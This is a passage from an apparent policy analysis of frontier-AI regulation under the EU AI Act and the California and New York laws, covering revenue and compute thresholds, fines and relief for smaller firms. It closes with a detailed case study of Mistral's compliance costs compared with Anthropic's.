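The revenue test gives smaller developers the most relief. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the safety framework, the risk summaries, the anonymous channel for employees and Illinois's audit, as well as the levy and ownership disclosure in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

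Gluck points out that a smaller frontier developer must still publish a transparency report with each new model. The report covers seven basic items, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. If the report takes ten hours to prepare, it costs $1,000 to $5,000. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

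Neither state sets a civil penalty for a smaller developer that ignores these duties, because the penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. In California, however, safety employees of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation, and a court can make the company pay their legal fees.

The test counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue is therefore "large" if a company with $2 billion in revenue controls it. The revenue of a minority investor without control doesn't count.

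Europe instead classifies companies by headcount and finances. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and at most €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. A small mid-cap has 250 to 749 employees and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Because a company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, a developer with 400 employees, €100 million in turnover and €1 billion worth of chips would still be a small mid-cap.

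The Omnibus extended several kinds of relief from SMEs to small mid-caps. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that growing companies should not face the rules for large enterprises as soon as they stop being SMEs. The law firm summary *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (Abreu Advogados) lists simpler documentation, sandbox access and capped fines among the benefits. ACT, the trade group behind the survey of small tech companies, had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), it welcomed the changes for addressing several of its members' concerns. Few of its members train large models, so the lack of relief for developers who do affects them little.

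Fines are the clearest example of relief that smaller firms get under the high-risk rules but not as model developers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that fines on SMEs and small mid-caps for breaching the high-risk rules are capped at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. For model developers of any size, the cap is the higher of those two amounts.

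| Company's turnover | Maximum for breaching high-risk rules | Maximum for breaching model duties |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million (SME) | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €150 million (small mid-cap) | €4.5 million | €15 million |

The SME could in theory be fined three quarters of a year's turnover. Proportionality would probably keep the actual fine much lower, but the Act's rules on fines for model developers, unlike its other rules on fines, don't mention a small company's economic viability.

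The safety chapter of the Code of Practice gives SMEs and small mid-caps simplified ways to comply with frontier obligations, such as exemptions from some reporting commitments. They still have to evaluate their models and manage the risks. On the earlier estimates, documentation makes up about 6% of the combined cost of documenting and evaluating a model, so even if the AI Office waived all the documentation, the developer would still pay about 94% of that cost.

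The EU's open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, and developers of other open models still need a copyright policy and a training summary. California and New York have no equivalent exemption and treat an open release like any other deployment.

### What happens when a developer crosses a line?

Suppose a developer without a safety team plans a training run just below 10^25 FLOP, then makes it 2% larger. The table uses the earlier cost estimates, in millions of dollars, and excludes security costs.

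| Item | 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Documentation | 0.01–0.5 | 0.01–0.5 |
| Evaluations | 0 | 0.16–8.6 |
| Incident reporting | 0 | 0.004–1.1 |
| Total compliance | 0.01–0.5 | 0.17–10.2 |

The extra computing costs about $0.4 million, while compliance costs rise by between $0.16 million and $9.7 million. The high end is based on the kind of testing a leading developer might do, and the increase would be smaller for a company that would have tested its model anyway. Security would add at least $1 million a year, according to the earlier low estimate.

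This gives a developer near the threshold a reason to stay below it. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 could cut it by a tenth, save about $2 million in computing and avoid the stricter duties, probably with only a slightly weaker model. But later training counts towards the total, so a developer at 0.99 × 10^25 could add only about 1% more before crossing the threshold.

Epoch AI found models just below the 10^25 threshold, including Meta's Llama 3 70B and 01.AI's Yi-Lightning. Both came out before the duties applied, so they are not good evidence that developers avoid the threshold. An unusual cluster of models released just below it after August 2025 would be better evidence.

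The jump at $500 million in revenue is gentler. A frontier developer that crosses that threshold has to pay for a framework, filings, an audit and New York's levy, which together cost $0.5 million to $8.1 million a year on the earlier estimates, or 0.1% to 1.6% of its revenue. It also gets some warning, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A fast-growing company is unlikely to turn away customers to stay below the threshold.

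The EU could reduce the jump in duties at its threshold by phasing them in. For example, developers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could run a basic set of tests, while those above 10^26 ran the full set. Regulators would then have to enforce two thresholds, and developers near either one would still have some reason to stay below it.

### What happens as computing gets cheaper?

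How quickly a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year and investment in it about threefold. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from better hardware and longer training runs. If it all came from hardware, the price of a fixed amount of computing would fall by about a third a year. The next table uses a more cautious figure of a quarter a year.

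| Training run | Cost now | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $22 million | $12 million | $7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $225 million | $127 million | $71 million |

Compliance costs might not fall as fast as training costs. If the added cost of crossing 10^25 stayed between $0.16 million and $9.7 million, it would rise from 0.7–44% of the run's cost to 2–139% in four years. But chip prices may not fall so steadily. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and a shortage could keep rental prices up for years.

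The European threshold is already far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends as much in about five hours as a 10^25 FLOP training run costs.

The number of models above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has also grown, from two in 2017 to 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). The number rose as investment grew and cheaper hardware let more developers train at that scale.

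Regulators can raise the threshold or prepare to supervise many more models. If the EU's threshold had been 10^26 in mid-2025, 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates would have fallen below it, including all six from Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed reviewing it regularly. In California, the Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

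Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it were set at a tenth of the largest known training run, it would have been 4.6 × 10^25 operations in mid-2025. Six models with estimates were above that, all from larger developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). But developers could not be sure of their duties in advance, because the threshold would depend on how much computing their competitors used. California's reviewers have to consider whether developers can find out before training if the law covers them, which favours a fixed threshold.

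Raising the threshold also increases safety risks, because better training methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 may be more dangerous than one trained with the same amount in 2024. The case for raising the threshold is therefore strongest if regulators can still act on a dangerous model below it, as the Commission can by designating the model as posing a systemic risk.

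### Could a small company build a dangerous model?

A revenue test protects small companies from costs, but the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's sales. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings in AGORA's copy of the law. They also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which might require more legislation.

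Revenue is an especially poor measure of the size of a research company that has not started selling anything. Such a company could raise $1 billion from investors, pay for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and still not count as a large frontier developer because it has no revenue. Even if it then earned $3 billion in its first year of sales, it would not become one until the following January.

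A small company may also have less reason to be careful. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company worth $200 million could not pay for $1 billion in damage, so the threat of lawsuits gives it less incentive to prevent the harm than it gives Google.

On the other side, a small developer usually has fewer users and is often behind the leaders, so its model may add little to what people can already do with other models. That argument is weaker if the leaders' models have good safeguards and the small developer's doesn't.

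The exemption saves developers little relative to the cost of training. The duties that begin at $500 million in revenue would cost at most 3.6% of a $225 million training run on the earlier high estimates, and 0.2% on the low ones. The exemption is therefore hard to justify by cost alone at today's prices, although the case for it will get stronger as a 10^26 run becomes cheaper.

New York's original test, based on computing costs, would have covered a company with investors but no sales, because a single $225 million training run would have exceeded the test's $100 million limit.

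## Does Mistral carry a disproportionate burden?

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, trains models close to the EU's threshold on a small fraction of Anthropic's budget. On the estimates below, compliance costs Mistral about 9 to 16 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs Anthropic. But even the high cost estimate is small compared with the money Mistral has raised, so compliance is unlikely to limit which models it can build.

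### Mistral's changing position

In November 2023, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the AI Act should not regulate foundation models. In a statement that Willison quotes, he compared them to the programming language C, which governments allow even though they ban malware written in it. Regulating only uses would have moved most of the compliance work from Mistral to its customers. That makes sense for a hiring tool, but a company that builds one has little reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

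By March 2025, Mensch was calling the Act "workable", though he still thought it premature and too focused on technology (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He was more concerned about Europe's fragmented market and whether European companies were ambitious enough about using AI.

Four months later, Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and other large European companies in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). They wanted simpler rules and more time to comply. The Commission did not pause the rules for models, though the Omnibus later postponed the high-risk rules.

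Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice. Companies could refuse to sign, as Meta did, but the Commission had indicated that it might be tougher on those that stayed out, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

In a later policy paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, Mistral argued that fragmented and duplicate reporting "place a disproportionate burden on smaller actors", but it did not estimate the cost. It asked for common templates across the AI Act, the EU's privacy law and the Data Act, a single platform for reporting incidents, and clearer thresholds for systemic risk. Only two of the paper's 22 numbered proposals are mainly about simplifying digital rules. Most of the others concern talent, capital, public contracts, computing and data, which fits Mensch's view that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem.

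One of the proposals would require AI providers with more than €500 million in annual revenue to publish the environmental impact of their systems, checked by an outside party, before they could bid for public contracts. Mistral's revenue was below that threshold in early 2026 but will exceed it if the company meets its target for the year. The calculation would use the local energy mix, which favours a company that trains in France, where most electricity is nuclear. Mistral therefore seems to object to particular reporting duties, but is willing to support others that might hurt its competitors more.

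### How large is Mistral?

VentureBeat reported that Mistral announced in May 2026 that it had 1,000 employees and was aiming for €1 billion ($1.17 billion) in revenue that year. Revelio Labs estimated the headcount at 1,277 in June (*How many employees does Mistral AI have?*). About 300 people work on the science team (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). No reliable figure exists for how many people work on safety.

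The revenue target is ambitious. In February, Mensch put annualised revenue at more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to Sharecast News (2026). Annualised revenue is calculated by scaling up revenue from a short recent period to a full year, so a company growing this fast could earn well above that figure over the year.

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. It had previously raised €2.7 billion, according to a Le Monde article quoted on a French investors' forum by chmuller (2026) in *Mistral AI*. The total is €5.7 billion, or about $6.7 billion. Mistral's spending on computing includes €1.2 billion for data centres in Sweden.

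### Are its models above the EU threshold?

The two Mistral models on Epoch AI's list, Mistral Large and Large 2, came out in 2024, so Mistral has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Its current duties depend mostly on newer models. Both compute estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI calculated the one for Mistral Large from the known cost of training and a cloud company's prices.

Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, is probably below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have about the same top speed as the H800 in the earlier cost formula. At 25% of that speed, the chips would need about five months to reach the threshold.

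Large 4, which Mistral released in October 2026, is harder to place. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs but gave no FLOP figure. Franzen reports that training took roughly two months. Each GPU can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so 60 days at 25% of top speed gives:

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.25 × 60 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The total would be 0.7 × 10^25 at 15% of top speed and 1.7 × 10^25 at 35%. The model uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, so by the usual approximation it would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens of training text.

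The number of GPUs is also somewhat uncertain. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) describes 3,800 chips that each contain two GPUs, which would double the estimate. But the lower count fits better with the capacity of Mistral's cluster, which *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) gives as 10 megawatts. Racks of these GPUs draw about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, so 3,800 GPUs would need about 6 megawatts and 7,600 would need about 13.

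Mistral then improved the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets feedback on the results. Deutscher reports that the attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day and that Mistral trained on just under half of them. Three weeks at that rate comes to about 2 × 10^23 operations, which adds less than 2% to the total from the main run.

Large 4 is therefore more likely than not a systemic-risk model, though only Mistral can say for certain. Mistral could also contest the classification. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. They reasoned that the Act's definition centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

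Nolan reports that Large 4 scored 41% on a test of coding agents and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, so Mistral could argue that its model is well behind. That argument would be harder to make because Mistral advertised the preview version as one of the world's top five models at finding and fixing security flaws, and cyberattacks are one of the main risks that regulators worry about.

### Which duties apply?

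If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral must meet both tiers of European duties, with no open-source exemption. Even if the model is below it, the exemption may not apply, because it requires a free and open-source licence and Franzen reported that Mistral planned to use a custom one.

Mistral has also outgrown Europe's relief for smaller companies, which covers those with up to 749 employees. Revelio Labs estimates that its workforce grew by 150% in the year to June 2026, so it had about 510 employees in mid-2025, shortly before the model duties began. EU size classes usually change only after a company exceeds the limits two years in a row, so Mistral may still formally count as a small mid-cap for a while, though the relief would save it little.

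The American laws don't currently cover Mistral as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, because it trained Large 4 with about an eighth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Crossing the threshold in two months would take about 31,000 of the same GPUs. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $180 million, which Mistral can now afford.

If Mistral meets its revenue target and then trains such a model, it will immediately become a large frontier developer. The framework, filings, audit and levy would then cost it another $0.5 million to $8.1 million a year, based on the earlier estimates.

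### The cost beside Anthropic's

For now, Mistral's compliance costs come from one systemic-risk model a year under European law. The earlier estimates for documentation, evaluations, a safety framework and incident reporting add up to between $0.2 million and $11.6 million, excluding the costs of security and delay. Anthropic has to comply with all four laws. For two models a year, and without deducting the safety work it already does, its costs are $0.8 million to $27 million.

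| | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $0.2–11.6 million | $0.8–27 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.02–1.0% of $1.17 billion (2026 target) | 0.002–0.06% of $44 billion (2026 pace) |
| Share of R&D computing | 0.2–8.7% of $133 million | 0.02–0.7% of $4.1 billion (2025) |
| Share of staff time | 0.06–1.1% of 1,000 employees | 0.02–0.3% of 5,000 employees (assumed) |

Anthropic's annual revenue is extrapolated from the first nine months of 2026. Mistral's R&D computing cost is estimated as the price of renting 3,800 GPUs for a year at $4 an hour each. That is plausible for a company whose largest training run costs about $22 million, since final runs made up a tenth to a quarter of R&D computing costs at the three developers with known figures. Mistral may have other clusters, in which case its percentages of R&D computing cost are too high.

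Mistral's compliance costs are lower than Anthropic's in dollars but much higher relative to its size. On the high estimates, they are about 16 times Anthropic's as a share of revenue and 13 times as a share of R&D computing spending. The revenue comparison depends on Mistral hitting its target. As a share of the $400 million in revenue from early in the year, Mistral's high estimate is 2.9%.

Documenting five smaller models would add a little to the cost, between $50,000 and $2.5 million, or less if some have open-source licences.

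### Existing safety work

The gap is wider if the comparison counts only new spending. Anthropic, which has an established safety team, would spend an additional $0.5 million to $9.3 million a year. If Mistral had to start from nothing, the share of its revenue spent on compliance would be about 47 times Anthropic's on the high estimates.

Mistral already does part of what the Act requires, however. Before releasing Large 4's weights, it spent about three weeks testing the model with cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities. It also reported that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious requests across three public benchmarks. But refusing cyberattack requests is only one safeguard against one kind of risk. Without a fuller account of Mistral's safety work, it isn't possible to say how much of the $11.6 million would be new spending.

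Mistral may need to improve its documentation. The European Open Source AI Index found no information on the data used to train Mistral's Large 3, which came out after the duty to publish a training summary began. The index may require more detail than the EU's template does, so the finding does not prove a breach.

Mistral may face legal costs too. In October 2025, Bertuzzi wrote in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* that a Dutch privacy investigation into distorted voting advice from chatbots could expose all three companies to claims under the AI Act. Answering such an inquiry probably costs each company a similar amount, which would burden Mistral most.

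### Open weights and the cost of security

The table leaves out security, the largest item in the earlier high estimate. Mistral avoids much of that cost because it publishes the weights of its main models. Once anyone can download a model, the developer no longer has to stop criminals or foreign states from stealing it. Mistral had to protect the finished Large 4 model for only about three weeks, between the preview and the release.

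If Mistral kept its weights secret and paid the high-case security cost of $72.8 million, its yearly compliance costs would rise to about $84 million. That is 7% of its revenue target and 63% of its estimated spending on R&D computing, enough to force it to train fewer or smaller models. The same $72.8 million is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue. If the EU came to expect very strong security from every developer of a closed model, security would be a far greater barrier to competition than paperwork for companies of Mistral's size.

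Once Mistral publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and users can train the safeguards away. It therefore has to find more of the dangers before release than the developer of a closed model, who can withdraw the model or add safeguards after an incident. This could push Mistral's evaluation costs towards the high estimate.

Delay probably costs Mistral little. The earlier high estimate assumed that a new model would earn $20 million a week in extra profit, which is nearly Mistral's entire weekly revenue if the company meets its revenue target. Mistral also kept training Large 4 during the three weeks of testing, and the model's score on the coding test rose from 28% to 41%.

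### Would the cost change what Mistral builds?

At $4 per GPU-hour, the low estimate of Mistral's compliance costs, $0.2 million, equals the price of 13 hours on its training cluster. The high estimate equals the price of about 32 days, or roughly half of another Large 4 training run. A company limited to its current computing budget would notice the high cost and might run fewer experiments.

But Mistral has just raised €3 billion, enough to cover the high estimate of its annual compliance bill for about 300 years. It is also planning larger models, according to Franzen. If the systemic-risk duties were a serious obstacle, Mistral could have cut Large 4's training compute by about a fifth, which would have kept the model below the threshold on the central estimate.

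Skilled staff may be harder to spare than money. If the 20 evaluators in the high estimate all came from the science team, Mistral would lose almost 7% of its researchers for 12 weeks.

The measures Mistral has asked for would save it very different amounts. Common templates and a single incident platform might halve the cost of documents, filings and incident reporting. On the high estimates, that would save $1.5 million, or 13% of the total cost. Evaluations make up about three quarters of the total, and Mistral would avoid most of those costs if the EU raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. In its policy paper, Mistral asks for clearer thresholds but doesn't propose a number.

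### Capital, customers and home advantage

The capital gap between Mistral and its American competitors is much larger than any difference compliance makes. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, about 21 times as much as Mistral. Mistral's total funding would cover about three months of Anthropic's average spending on computing and infrastructure in 2026.

In its policy paper, Mistral blames this partly on European finance. It reports that Europe accounts for 5% of the world's venture capital funds and the United States for 52%. European insurers and pension funds invest less than 1% of their assets in AI and other advanced technology, compared with 5–10% in the United States. Mistral wants more investment, but it cites the European Commission for most of these figures, and the funding gap is clear.

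Market fragmentation also costs Mistral money. A company that raises capital across Europe may have to refile documents in each country, with new translations and local lawyers. These regulatory burdens come from company and financial law, so repealing the AI Act's model duties would not remove them.

As a European company, Mistral needs lawyers who know EU law for the rest of its business, so it can learn the AI Act more cheaply than a newcomer to Europe. This advantage doesn't narrow the gap with Anthropic by much. If Anthropic needed 500 extra hours from European lawyers at $1,000 an hour, the $500,000 bill would be about 0.001% of its revenue.

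The effect on sales could matter more than the cost of compliance. Mistral advertises a service that it runs entirely itself under European law, and it sells to banks, manufacturers and other companies with strict rules of their own. Such customers may prefer a supplier that can document its models. If Mistral meets its revenue target, its 125 or so large customers will bring in at most about $9 million each on average. Two contracts of that size that it would otherwise have lost would bring in more than the high compliance bill.

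There is little direct evidence, though, that customers choose Mistral for its compliance. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that regulated industries ask above all for "business continuity", because they worry about losing access to closed models. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. A company that has downloaded Mistral's weights can keep using them whatever the US government decides, and this advantage doesn't depend on the AI Act.
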